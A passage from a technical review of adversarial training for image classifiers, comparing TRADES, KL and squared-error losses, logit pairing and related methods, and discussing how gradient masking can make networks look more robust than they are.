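$$R^{D}_{\text{usual}} \;\le\; R^{D}_{\text{TRADES}}(\beta) \;\le\; (1+2\beta)\,R^{D}_{\text{usual}}$$

The left side is the triangle inequality again, going from the label to the perturbed prediction through the clean one. For the right side, the distance between the clean and perturbed predictions is at most the sum of their distances from the label, so the TRADES loss is at most (1 + β) times the clean error plus β times the perturbed error. Neither error can exceed the worst error in the set, which gives the factor 1 + 2β.

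If either loss goes to zero, so does the other. At β = 6, however, the factor is 13, which is large enough for the two losses to rank a pair of networks differently. For the worked image, with absolute differences, the usual error is 1.2 and the TRADES loss is 4.2, a ratio of 3.5. The theorem does not hold for the losses in common use. With KL and β = 1, for example, the left-hand inequality fails for the same image.

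### Squared error in place of KL

Training with true metrics worked badly. Pang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with cross-entropy adversarial training, swapping in different measures at three learning rates. For each measure, the table gives the run with the highest accuracy under ten-step PGD. The Jensen–Shannon divergence appears as a square because it is the square of a metric.

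| Measure | Clean | PGD | Clean, squared | PGD, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of absolute differences | 70.02 | 47.76 | 81.49 | 52.00 |
| 2-norm | 77.98 | 52.74 | 80.59 | 54.63 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 68.50 | 46.49 | 81.27 | 51.85 |
| KL | 82.74 | 53.02 | – | – |

Squaring fixes most of the problem. A squared distance has a steeper slope where the prediction is worse, so training concentrates on the examples the network hasn't learnt. A second theorem extends the SCORE bound to squares and other increasing convex functions of a metric. Pang and colleagues then chose squared error (the squared 2-norm) and compared it with KL over five runs each, using AutoAttack at 8/255 and β = 6 for TRADES.

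| Method | Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy adversarial | KL | 82.46 ± 0.41 | 48.39 ± 0.14 |
| | squared error | 82.13 ± 0.14 | 49.41 ± 0.27 |
| | squared error, clipped | 82.80 ± 0.16 | 49.63 ± 0.17 |
| TRADES | KL | 81.47 ± 0.12 | 49.14 ± 0.16 |
| | squared error | 83.50 ± 0.05 | 49.44 ± 0.35 |
| | squared error, clipped | 83.75 ± 0.14 | 49.57 ± 0.28 |

In the clipped rows, they capped the loss value at each training step.

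Squared error raises the robust accuracy of cross-entropy adversarial training by a point and leaves its clean accuracy about the same. With TRADES, it raises clean accuracy by two points with no clear change in robustness. Lowering β would also raise clean accuracy, but in Zhang and colleagues' sweep, going from β = 5 to β = 3 raised it by 2.1 points and reduced robustness by a full point. So squared error seems to modestly improve the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness.

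Replacing KL with squared error also moves TRADES from one point behind cross-entropy adversarial training in clean accuracy to 1.4 points ahead, at the same robustness. So at least some of the clean accuracy that TRADES loses relative to cross-entropy training comes from using KL to compare the two outputs, rather than from the comparison itself.

I doubt that the theory explains the gain, though.

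The squared sum of absolute differences and the Jensen–Shannon divergence have the same kind of guarantee as squared error, but both did worse than KL on clean and robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues also derive a SCORE bound for the ordinary KL loss, using Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the squared sum of absolute differences by twice the KL divergence. Since all four losses have guarantees, squared error's advantage probably comes from how it behaves in training. The comparison also isn't perfectly controlled, since the squared-error runs used a starting learning rate of 0.05 and the KL runs used 0.1.

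With more data, β gets cheaper. Pang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 with squared-error TRADES on CIFAR-10 plus a million generated images.

| β | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 86.64 | 60.78 |
| 5 | 87.19 | 61.05 |
| 4 | 87.89 | 61.11 |
| 3 | 88.60 | 60.89 |
| 2 | 89.28 | 60.13 |

Lowering β from 6 to 3 raises clean accuracy by two points without reducing robustness. An earlier KL-based network of the same design, trained on the same number of generated images, reached 85.97% clean accuracy and 60.73% robust accuracy. Pang and colleagues changed both the divergence and β, so the improvement over that network can't be attributed to squared error alone.

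The SCORE paper concedes that an empirical trade-off remains. SCORE reconciles accuracy and robustness on average over the true distribution, but the two can still conflict on a finite training set. The paper's results support this, since its best TRADES result without extra data is 83.75% clean accuracy, about ten points below an ordinary network.

### Separate targets for clean and perturbed images

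Several recent methods still train the perturbed prediction to match a target but prevent it from degrading the clean prediction. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2024) reports a much better balance between clean and robust accuracy than TRADES and MART on both of its datasets. Its method, AR-AT, controls this balance through the training radius. Trained at 9/255, it beat LBGAT, an earlier method that uses a second network as a guide, on both clean and robust accuracy.

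*D2R* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) also trains a guide network, on clean images and labels, alongside the robust one. The robust network learns to match its output on the perturbed image to the guide's output on the clean image, under squared error plus KL. A further term, meant to align the two networks on clean images, penalises the absolute difference between the KL divergences in the two directions. That is an odd choice, because the difference can be zero when the networks strongly disagree. If one predicts (0.9, 0.1) and the other (0.1, 0.9), both divergences are 1.76 and the penalty is zero, so the other terms have to align the networks.

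*Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) trains a small student network to copy a fixed ordinary teacher on clean images and a fixed TRADES-trained teacher on perturbed ones. The student also matches the robust teacher's internal features. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, adding the ordinary teacher to a baseline with only the robust teacher raised clean accuracy from 83.25% to 84.08%, while accuracy under AutoAttack changed from 51.81% to 51.69%. A variant that also copies the ordinary teacher's features reached 84.02% clean accuracy and 51.89% under AutoAttack.

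The gain in clean accuracy depends on the training settings. When Takahashi and colleagues relaxed the weight penalty and used a stronger training attack, the feature-copying variant gained 0.76 points of clean accuracy over the baseline but lost 0.39 points under AutoAttack. Students much smaller than the teacher did worse with two teachers than with one, and their robust accuracy fell faster as they got smaller.

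## How do the two losses behave during training?

A training step moves the weights against the gradient of the loss, and both losses reach the weights only through the logits. Write G(x) for the table of rates at which each logit changes as each weight changes, for an input x. The gradient of adversarial cross-entropy is then

$$G(x')^\top\big(p(x')-y\big)$$

The signal is the perturbed prediction minus the label, passed back through the network at the perturbed image. The TRADES gradient has three parts:

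$$G(x)^\top\big(p(x)-y\big)+\beta\,G(x')^\top\big(p(x')-p(x)\big)+\beta\,G(x)^\top F\big(z(x)-z(x')\big)$$

Here F is again the Fisher matrix of the softmax at the clean prediction. The first term comes from ordinary training on the clean image. The second pulls the prediction on the perturbed image toward the clean prediction, and the third pulls the clean prediction toward the perturbed one. *$\ell_\infty$-Robustness and Beyond* (2021) derives the same split for the cross-entropy version of the penalty. It computes the gradient once with the clean output held constant and once with the perturbed output held constant, then adds the two.

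An untrained ten-class network gives every class a probability of about 0.1 for any input. Adversarial cross-entropy therefore starts with a large gradient at the attacked image, −0.9 on the true class's logit and +0.1 on each of the others. TRADES starts with the same gradient at the clean image. The other two parts of its gradient are close to zero because the clean and adversarial outputs hardly differ yet. TRADES therefore begins as ordinary training and becomes adversarial training later.

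The last part of the gradient is contentious. *Rethinking Invariance Regularization in Adversarial Training to Improve Robustness-Accuracy Trade-off* calls it "corruption", because it pulls a good clean output towards a damaged one. Its experiments add a penalty on the distance between clean and perturbed features to the usual classification losses. The penalty and those losses gave opposing gradients to more than 40% of the parameters. Freezing the clean features reduced the conflict, but on its own it lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 from 46.50% to 45.21%. Freezing helped only when clean and perturbed images also had separate batch normalisation layers, which rescale activations using batch averages. It then raised robust accuracy from 47.96% to 49.30% and clean accuracy from 84.35% to 85.51%.

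### The squared error inside the KL divergence

Cui, Tian and colleagues (2024) proved in *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* that the KL divergence has the same gradients as a weighted squared error plus a cross-entropy. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the work in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, which they revised in June 2026.

The derivation starts from the gradients of KL(p ‖ p′) with respect to the two sets of logits, z for the clean image and z′ for the perturbed one:

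$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z'_j}=p'_j-p_j,\qquad \frac{\partial\,\mathrm{KL}}{\partial z_j}=\sum_k p_j\,p_k\,\big[(z_j-z_k)-(z'_j-z'_k)\big]$$

The gradient on the perturbed logits is that of a cross-entropy whose target is the frozen clean prediction. The bracket in the other gradient is the change in the gap between two logits. If the weights p_j p_k and the perturbed logits are frozen, the expression is linear in the clean logits, so it is the slope of a sum of squares. With a bar over everything frozen, the combined loss is

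$$\frac14\sum_{j,k}\overline{p_j\,p_k}\,\Big[(z_j-z_k)-\overline{(z'_j-z'_k)}\Big]^2-\sum_j\overline{p_j}\,\log p'_j$$

The factor of a quarter cancels the 2 that comes from squaring and the 2 that comes from counting every pair twice.

The earlier worked image, with clean prediction (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and perturbed prediction (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), shows how the squared error works.

| Pair of classes | Weight | Clean gap | Perturbed gap | Change in gap |
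|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0.14 | 1.25 | −0.22 | 1.48 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.07 | 1.95 | 1.39 | 0.56 |
| 2 and 3 | 0.02 | 0.69 | 1.61 | −0.92 |

The gradient on the clean logit of class 1 is 0.14 × 1.48 + 0.07 × 0.56 = 0.246. Multiplying it by β = 6 gives the force of 1.47 found earlier. The squared error is 0.172, which matches the quadratic approximation to the divergence because it is the same expression applied to the actual change in the logits. The combined loss and the KL divergence have the same gradients but different values, here 1.18 and 0.208.

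In this form, the squared error acts only on the clean logits and the cross-entropy only on the perturbed ones, so freezing the clean prediction removes the squared error. This always happens in knowledge distillation, where a student network copies a fixed teacher.

Cui and colleagues also object to the weights, which come from the prediction on a single image and so emphasise the wrong class when the network misclassifies that image. The weights also shrink as the network becomes confident. With a clean prediction of (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the largest weight is 0.0098, a fourteenth of its value in the table.

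Their generalised loss, GKL, makes two changes:

- **Gradients on both sides.** The squared error now acts on the perturbed logits too. In the worked image, this raises the pull on the perturbed logit of class 1 from 0.30 to 0.55.
- **Smoother weights.** The weights come from the average prediction for the image's true class, and a power γ = 0.4 flattens them. The power alone would shrink the fourteenfold difference to about threefold.

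They tested the changes one at a time on CIFAR-100. The baseline was TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation and an attack budget that grew during training.

| Loss | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| KL | 62.87 | 30.29 |
| Squared error plus cross-entropy, equivalent to KL | 62.54 | 30.20 |
| Gradients on both sides | 62.69 | 30.42 |
| Also flattened weights, from each image | 64.15 | 31.70 |
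| Also flattened weights, from class averages | 65.76 | 31.91 |

The KL loss and its rewritten form agree to within 0.1 points of robust accuracy, as expected from the theorem. Correcting the asymmetry adds only 0.2 points, about the size of ordinary variation between runs. Nearly all the improvement comes from the weights. Weighting every pair of classes equally gives 67.99% clean and 30.98% robust accuracy, better than KL on both. This fits Pang and colleagues' finding that squared error can replace KL without harm, although their loss uses probabilities and this one uses logits.

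The gain in clean accuracy is less certain than it appears in the table. Elsewhere, the revision reports the same 31.91% robust accuracy for the GKL network but 63.40% clean accuracy, barely above the baseline.

The cleanest comparison uses generated training images, because Cui and colleagues changed only the loss in an existing training recipe. With a WRN-28-10 and 20 million generated images on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose from 67.31% to 67.75% and clean accuracy fell from 92.44% to 92.16%. With 50 million on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rose from 38.83% to 39.37% and clean accuracy from 72.58% to 73.65%. Without extra images, a WRN-34-10 trained with GKL reached 57.09% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 56.17% for TRADES with adversarial weight perturbation, but the TRADES network was trained without the growing attack budget. So the loss seems to add about half a point of robust accuracy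 with everything else equal. It also has more settings to tune, since its two terms have separate weights.

### Fitting random labels

Ordinary networks can memorise a training set with random labels. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong and colleagues asked whether adversarially trained networks can too. This is much harder, because the network must give the same arbitrary label throughout each image's perturbation set. They trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with labels drawn uniformly from the ten classes, using ten-step PGD at 8/255 and β = 6 for TRADES.

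With random labels, TRADES reached 99.80% training accuracy on clean images and 99.55% on perturbed ones, but its clean test accuracy was 9.79%, which is chance level. Cross-entropy adversarial training never converged on them. With true labels, both methods reached nearly 100% on the training set, so the difference appears only when the labels are hard to fit.

Dong and colleagues tried to make cross-entropy training converge with larger networks, a one-step attack, and other optimisers and learning rates, but none of these worked. Cross-entropy training converged at a perturbation budget of 1/255 but not at 2/255 or above. The two losses also differed in this way on CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with two other architectures, and under a 2-norm attack. TRADES still fitted the labels at 16/255, but neither method reached full robust training accuracy at 32/255.

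Regularisation affected memorisation more than the paper implies when it concludes that the effect is not significant. With both data augmentation and weight decay, the model trained with TRADES matched the labels of only 69.62% of the perturbed training images.

Random labels are an artificial test, but cross-entropy training also failed in milder conditions. It failed with 80% random labels, and with true labels at a perturbation budget of 64/255, where TRADES reached about 50% training accuracy.

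### Gradients that jump

In the first 25 epochs of training on random labels, TRADES gained clean training accuracy but no robust accuracy. It learned the perturbed images afterwards. The gradient of the KL term was much smaller than that of the clean cross-entropy at first, but later became larger.

Cross-entropy training has no such warm-up, and Dong and colleagues argue that its gradients are too unstable to manage without one. Write L for the clean loss and J for the worst loss in the perturbation set. Suppose that moving the input by a distance r changes the gradient of L with respect to the weights by at most K·r. Then for any two sets of weights θ₁ and θ₂,

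$$\|\nabla J(\theta_1)-\nabla J(\theta_2)\|\le\|\nabla L(\theta_1)-\nabla L(\theta_2)\|+2\varepsilon K$$

The worst input is within ε of the clean one, so for any weights the adversarial gradient is within εK of the clean gradient. Applying this at two sets of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, adds 2εK to the bound on the difference between their adversarial gradients. As θ₁ approaches θ₂, the difference between the clean gradients should vanish, but the 2εK remains, so the bound allows the adversarial gradient to jump.

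The jump occurs in a classifier with a single weight w. Let the score be w·x, the clean input 0, the label +1 and the perturbation budget ε = 0.1. If w is slightly negative, the attacker moves x to +0.1, and the gradient of the logistic loss with respect to w is about −0.05. If w is slightly positive, the attacker moves x to −0.1, and the gradient is about +0.05. The gradient at the clean input is zero for every w. Since K is one half here, the jump of 0.1 equals the theorem's upper bound of 2εK. The KL divergence is about (0.1w)²/8 near w = 0, and its gradient passes smoothly through zero as w changes sign.

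The theorem does not show that TRADES is more stable, as Dong and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. Their assumption concerns the cross-entropy of the true class, but the KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all classes. A similar bound for TRADES needs a separate assumption, with its own constant K′, and ends in 2βεK′. Nothing relates K′ to K. At β = 6, the TRADES bound is smaller only if K′ is less than a sixth of K.

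The case for TRADES is therefore empirical. Dong and colleagues moved a network's initial weights a short way in a random direction and measured how much the gradient of each training loss changed. The gradient changed abruptly for cross-entropy adversarial training but gradually for TRADES and ordinary training. This test favours TRADES because the outputs of an untrained network hardly vary, which makes the KL term negligible.

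Their better evidence comes from changing the training loss to (1 − γ) times the clean cross-entropy plus γ times the adversarial cross-entropy, and raising γ slowly from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy training then fitted the random labels, so a good starting point was enough and the divergence term wasn't necessary.

*Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) proves a related bound in which the possible jump in the gradient grows with the distance between the worst perturbations at neighbouring weights. That distance is especially large for sparse attacks, which change a few pixels by any amount. On CIFAR-10, with a PreActResNet-18 and a one-step attack in training, the cross-entropy method ended with 0.0% robust accuracy and the TRADES version with 31.0%. With a twenty-step attack, cross-entropy reached 36.2% and TRADES 61.7%. Because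 TRADES can also have unstable gradients, *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) tracks the gradient norms of both terms in the TRADES loss.

### Two short steps or one long one

Wu and colleagues attribute the easier optimisation to the shape of the loss. A Bregman divergence is the height of a convex curve at one point above the tangent drawn at another point. Using negative entropy as the curve gives the KL divergence, and using the sum of squares gives squared error.

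Because the curve bends, one long step costs more than two short ones. Covering a distance of 1 in one step costs 1 in squared error, while two steps of one half cost 0.25 each. This is why, with two classes, TRADES at β = 1 has a lower loss than adversarial cross-entropy: it stops at the clean prediction on the way from the label to the perturbed one. For any number of classes, the saving is

$$\sum_j (y_j-p_j)\,\log\frac{p_j}{p'_j}$$

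which is 0.351 in the worked image.

Wu and colleagues add an intermediate image to TRADES, taken from the second of the ten PGD steps. In a separate method, they reward entropy. To support this method, they prove for two classes that if two networks choose the same class everywhere in the perturbation sets, the one with higher entropy has the smaller divergence term. In some cases, they also assume that the attack moves both networks' probabilities equally far. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with each method and averaged three runs. Their λ is the same as β in TRADES.

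| λ | TRADES, clean | TRADES, AutoAttack | Extra stop, clean | Extra stop, AutoAttack | Entropy reward, clean | Entropy reward, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83.62 | 46.92 | 84.98 | 46.84 | 87.14 | 44.22 |
| 6 | 81.45 | 48.04 | 83.20 | 48.82 | 85.64 | 46.58 |
| 9 | 79.42 | 48.53 | 81.37 | 49.40 | 84.69 | 47.82 |
| 12 | 77.91 | 48.20 | 80.31 | 49.41 | 83.52 | 48.71 |
| 21 | 75.03 | 47.64 | 77.18 | 48.72 | 81.23 | 49.04 |

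Robust accuracy peaks at λ = 9 for TRADES and at larger λ for the extra stop and the entropy reward. Comparing peaks understates the gain because the methods' clean accuracies differ at their peaks. At about 83.5% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is 46.92% for TRADES, 48.82% for the extra stop and 48.71% for the entropy reward. Cross-entropy training in the same setup reaches 45.83%.

Adding a stop halfway has partly the same effect as lowering λ. For small changes, the divergence grows with the square of the distance, so the stop cuts the total penalty in half. But no value of λ in the TRADES columns matches the best results with the extra stop, so the smaller penalty doesn't explain all of the gain.

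### Margin against smoothness

In *Bridged adversarial training*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2023) trained a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each loss. The two networks had similar accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack, 53.94% for cross-entropy and 52.98% for TRADES. The cross-entropy network had larger margins, where the margin is the true class's probability minus the largest other probability. The TRADES network was smoother, as measured by the KL divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions.

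They attribute the smaller margins to the divergence term. For two classes, its gradient through the clean prediction p, where p is the true class's probability, is

$$\frac12\left(\log\frac{p}{p'}-\log\frac{1-p}{1-p'}\right)\nabla M(x)$$

where M is the margin. The bracket is positive whenever the attack has lowered the true class's probability, so minimising the divergence reduces the clean margin. A stronger attack creates a bigger gap between p and p′, which makes the effect worse. With p = 0.7 and p′ = 0.4, the factor in front of ∇M is 0.63.

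The proposed remedy is to add an intermediate prediction between the two, usually for the image halfway between the clean and perturbed ones. If the network gives this image a probability of 0.55, the factor falls to 0.32. The results are percentages under AutoAttack, at the same budget as in training.

| Dataset and network | Budget | Cross-entropy | TRADES | Bridged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.3 | 88.64 | 92.31 | 92.19 |
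| MNIST, LeNet | 0.45 | 11.35 | 0.53 | 76.09 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 8/255 | 50.87 | 48.90 | 52.41 |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 16/255 | 24.24 | 14.63 | 25.06 |
| Tiny ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 8/255 | 11.52 | 12.03 | 12.53 |

The two standard losses failed differently on MNIST at 0.45. The cross-entropy network assigned every image to the same class, so its clean and robust accuracy were both 11.35%. The TRADES network classified 99.42% of clean images correctly but had almost no robustness, so it never got past its warm-up.

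The CIFAR-10 comparison at 8/255 mixes the effect of the loss with the effect of the attack. Kim and colleagues generated the attacks for bridged training with cross-entropy, and Gowal and colleagues found that cross-entropy attacks also improved TRADES without extra images. Bridged training's lead at 8/255 also disappears in stronger setups. With 500,000 extra images, it scored 59.54% and TRADES 59.45%. With adversarial weight perturbation on a ResNet-18, it scored 50.42% and TRADES 51.05%. At 16/255, it still led TRADES by 2.7 points with the extra images and by 5.0 with weight perturbation.

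### Where the accounts agree

All three accounts of optimisation treat the clean prediction as an intermediate point between the label and the perturbed prediction. Dong and colleagues show that the network reaches this point first, and Wu and colleagues show that it shortens the steps. Kim and colleagues add another intermediate point. Their bridged loss has almost the same form as the one Wu and colleagues use to add a point, although the two groups argue for it differently.

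Wu and colleagues disagree with Kim and colleagues about confidence. Wu's group wants predictions with higher entropy, while Kim's group regards the small margins of TRADES as its weakness. Both groups improved on TRADES with the same kind of intermediate image, so neither explanation is needed to account for the improvement. A weaker pull on the clean prediction would explain both results.

That pull is also the "corruption" gradient, and it is the squared error that Cui and colleagues keep but reweight. Removing, weakening and reweighting it have each improved some networks, so its presence alone can't be what limits TRADES.

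The accounts also conflict with some results at large perturbation budgets. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, TRADES scored almost ten points lower than cross-entropy training, whereas it should have its greatest advantage at large budgets if stable gradients were decisive.

The experiments behind the Bregman account use small networks, a ResNet-18 and three other compact designs, and its proofs cover only two-class problems. The sparse-attack evidence comes from a single PreActResNet-18, and the most dramatic result for bridged training comes from a LeNet on MNIST. The random-label experiments, the main CIFAR-10 results for bridged training and the GKL results all use WRN-28-10 or WRN-34-10 networks. Dong and colleagues also trained a WRN-70-16 on random labels, but only to confirm that cross-entropy training still failed.

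## Can a loss on output change make a model only look robust?

Training computes the penalty on output change only at the point where the attack stops. A network can therefore lower the penalty either by keeping its output steady across the whole perturbation set, which is real robustness, or by becoming hard to attack, so that the training attack misses large changes that still exist. The second outcome is gradient masking, and it has misled researchers about at least three output-divergence methods.

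### How a bumpy surface hides an error

In a hypothetical example, an attacker may change one pixel value by up to 8 levels in either direction. As the value increases, the divergence between the clean and perturbed predictions rises from zero to a low peak at +2, falls until +3.5, then rises to a higher peak at +7. The prediction is wrong from +5 onwards.

The TRADES attack starts within a fraction of a level of the clean value, say at +0.3. A step of 2 levels takes it to +2.3, just past the low peak in the divergence. The slope there points back, so the next step returns it to +0.3. After ten steps the attack is again at +0.3, where the divergence is almost zero, so the divergence term barely changes the weights.

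Other attacks find the error easily. An attack with steps of 4 levels moves from +0.3 to +4.3, past the trough, and then to the limit of +8. An attack with small steps and a random start reaches the high crest whenever it starts above +3.5. This happens 28% of the time, and ten restarts raise the chance to 96%. A CIFAR image has 3,072 such values, so a random start can be far less likely to land in the region that leads to the error.

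Adversarial cross-entropy has the same weakness, since it is also computed at a point that an attack found. The collapse of training on one-step attacks is an example.

### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, added a penalty on the distance between the logits z of clean and perturbed images:

$$J + \lambda\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} D\big(z(x_i),\,z(x_i')\big)$$

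Here J is the cross-entropy over a batch of m images and their perturbed copies, and D is a squared-error distance. The attack raises the cross-entropy, not D. They argued that ordinary adversarial training teaches the model to label a perturbed cat picture "cat" but gives it no signal that the picture resembles the original.

Adversarial Logit Pairing tested its method on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. Training took about six days on 53 graphics processors. The paper used targeted attacks, which succeed only if the network outputs one chosen wrong class, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet can succeed by making the network confuse two similar dog breeds. Under targeted attacks, the best earlier defence had 1.5% accuracy, adversarial training on a mix of clean and perturbed images had 3.9%, and logit pairing had 27.9%.

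Their strongest attack took ten steps of 2/255, so it could move a pixel value by at most 20/255. The allowed range was 32/255 wide, so a value that started near one end could not reach the other.

Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked the ImageNet network that Kannan's group had released. Raising the number of attack steps from 20 to 100 cut accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, accuracy fell to 0.6%, and the network predicted the class chosen by the attack 98.6% of the time. An untargeted attack cut accuracy to 0.1%. The loss around test images was sometimes bumpier than for an ordinary network, and lower close to the image. Attacks still succeeded when given more steps.

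Kannan's group replied that the published figures came from other, unreleased networks. The 27.9% figure is also for an Inception network, while Engstrom and colleagues attacked a residual one. Their attack showed that the released network was not robust, but it did not test the published figure.

Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, filled much of that gap by training their own networks. They also tested logit squeezing, which penalises large logits, takes little compute and uses no adversarial images. Kannan's group, which proposed the method, had reported 86.4% accuracy under attack for it on MNIST, against 93.2% for adversarial training. The table compares PGD at its default settings with the strongest version Mosbach's group ran, which took more and larger steps from up to 10,000 random starts. The perturbation budgets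 are 0.3 for MNIST and 16/255 for the other datasets. Tiny ImageNet is a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Training | Clean | Default PGD | Strongest PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Logit squeezing | 98.8 | 70.6 | 5.0 |
| | Half of each batch perturbed | 99.1 | 95.6 | 88.2 |
| | Half perturbed, with pairing | 98.3 | 97.2 | 89.9 |
| | All perturbed | 98.9 | 95.2 | 88.0 |
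| | All perturbed, with pairing | 98.4 | 96.6 | 85.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Logit squeezing | 81.7 | 27.0 | 1.7 |
| | Half perturbed | 73.8 | 18.6 | 7.3 |
| | Half perturbed, with pairing | 70.4 | 21.8 | 10.5 |
| | All perturbed | 65.7 | 16.0 | 6.7 |
| | All perturbed, with pairing | 65.7 | 19.0 | 6.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Pairing, network released by Kannan's group | 72.0 | 31.8 | 3.6 |
| | Half perturbed | 46.3 | 25.1 | 9.4 |
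| | Half perturbed, with pairing | 45.2 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| | All perturbed | 41.2 | 25.5 | 16.3 |
| | All perturbed, with pairing | 37.0 | 25.4 | 16.5 |

Logit squeezing gave almost no robustness. The results for adversarial logit pairing are less clear. Under the strongest attack, it added 1.7 to 4.1 points of accuracy when half of each batch was clean, and between −2.3 and +0.2 points when every image was perturbed. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so sampling error is about a point, but the pattern holds on all three datasets. Pairing seems to compensate for weaker adversarial training but add little when every image is already perturbed. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether a stronger attack would remove even the small gains.

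The attack's results also varied between starts. On some images, only a few of the 10,000 starts raised the cross-entropy above 2.30, which guarantees a misclassification with ten classes. Mądry's group had seen no such variation on their adversarially trained networks.

### What TRADES does differently

Zhang and colleagues explain in the TRADES paper that logit pairing maximises one quantity in its attack and penalises another, while TRADES searches for the input with the largest divergence and penalises that same divergence. With TRADES, a large change in output therefore can't remain after training just because the attack maximised a different quantity.

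A mismatch between the attack's loss and the training loss probably matters less than it seems. Gowal and colleagues created this mismatch by pairing the TRADES update with a cross-entropy attack. Compared with standard TRADES, the drop in accuracy from their weak test to their strong one was smaller on CIFAR-10 alone and larger with extra images. Matching the two losses also doesn't prevent a loss surface on which the attack stalls, as in the single-pixel example.

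The robustness of the original TRADES network on CIFAR-10 looks real. Its accuracy was 56.61% under PGD with 20 steps and 56.43% with 1,000. Its accuracy was 70.14% on adversarial images made on another robust network, so attacks that used its own gradients worked much better, as expected if its gradients aren't masked. AutoAttack lowered its accuracy further, to 53.08%, which is an ordinary drop for a network without serious masking.

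### MART's misleading scores

Like logit pairing, MART attacks the cross-entropy and penalises a divergence. Gowal and colleagues found that it tends to produce moderate gradient masking against weak attacks such as 20-step PGD. In their most extreme case, a WRN-70-16 trained with extra images scored 71.08% under that attack and 60.63% under their stronger set. This ten-point drop is larger than any difference between TRADES and cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 in their study.

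They don't identify the cause of the masking. One candidate is MART's extra term, which widens the margin over the most probable wrong class. Margin losses also caused masking elsewhere in their experiments, but there the margin loss was used to generate the attack, not to update the weights.

### TRADES runs that go wrong

*Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, by Li and colleagues (2024), reports that TRADES itself sometimes produces a masked network. The same settings can give a sound network in one run and a masked one in another. Two runs on CIFAR-100, both with β = 3 and a batch size of 256, differed in this way.

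| Run | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41 | 20.27 | 4.14 |
| Unstable | 28.72 | 10.42 | 18.30 |

A researcher who compared the runs using PGD would pick the unstable one, which scores four points higher but is about half as robust.

How often this happens depends heavily on the settings. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs at β = 3 were unstable, but only one of ten at β = 6. Smaller batches, higher learning rates and more classes also made instability more likely, so it is a greater risk on CIFAR-100 than on CIFAR-10. Ten runs per setting are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and one in ten is compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 45%. Still, the difference between the two values of β is very unlikely to be chance.

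Surprisingly, rugged loss surfaces appeared more often in the runs with smaller β. If the penalty itself caused them, they should appear more often with larger β. A lighter penalty may let the clean cross-entropy build a steeper, more confident function, on which an attack with fixed steps stalls more easily. This is a guess, but it suggests that the explanation for logit squeezing doesn't transfer directly to TRADES.

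### Diagnosing and repairing a run

Li and colleagues attribute the false scores to gradient masking, based on the inner maximisation, the gradients, and a measure called the first-order stationary condition, or FOSC. If g is the gradient of the attack's loss at its final point x′, then under the maximum norm

$$\mathrm{FOSC}(x') = \max_{x''\in B(x)} (x''-x')\cdot g = \varepsilon\|g\|_1 - (x'-x)\cdot g$$

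The first-order stationary condition (FOSC) is how much further the attack could raise its loss if the slope at x′ continued to the edge of the perturbation set. A value of zero means that, judging by the slope, the attack can't raise the loss any further. In the single-pixel example, the attack stops at +0.3, where the loss is still rising. If the slope there is 0.1 per level, the FOSC is 8 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.77, even though the divergence is almost zero. A high FOSC is therefore a sign that the loss is low because the search failed.

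If the gradient g vanishes, FOSC is also zero, so the attack appears to have converged even though it has made no progress.

Some unstable runs recovered during training without any intervention, which Li and colleagues call self-healing. This may happen when an attack eventually finds a loss peak that earlier attacks missed, and the sudden large loss produces a large correction to the weights. Even when a run recovers, early stopping that relies on a few steps of PGD may well keep a checkpoint from the masked phase.

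Besides changing the settings or retraining, Li and colleagues recommend adding Gaussian noise to the training images only when the FOSC passes a threshold. The noise moves the attack's starting points, and an attack that gets stuck in a trough from one starting point may not get stuck from another.

Adding noise is unlikely to prevent false robustness in general. Mosbach's group trained their logit-squeezing networks on noisy images throughout, but accuracy on MNIST still fell from 70.6% to 5.0% under a stronger attack. Those networks never trained on adversarial images, though. TRADES attacks every batch, so noise can help more there by restarting attacks that stall.

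### How much of this is specific to TRADES?

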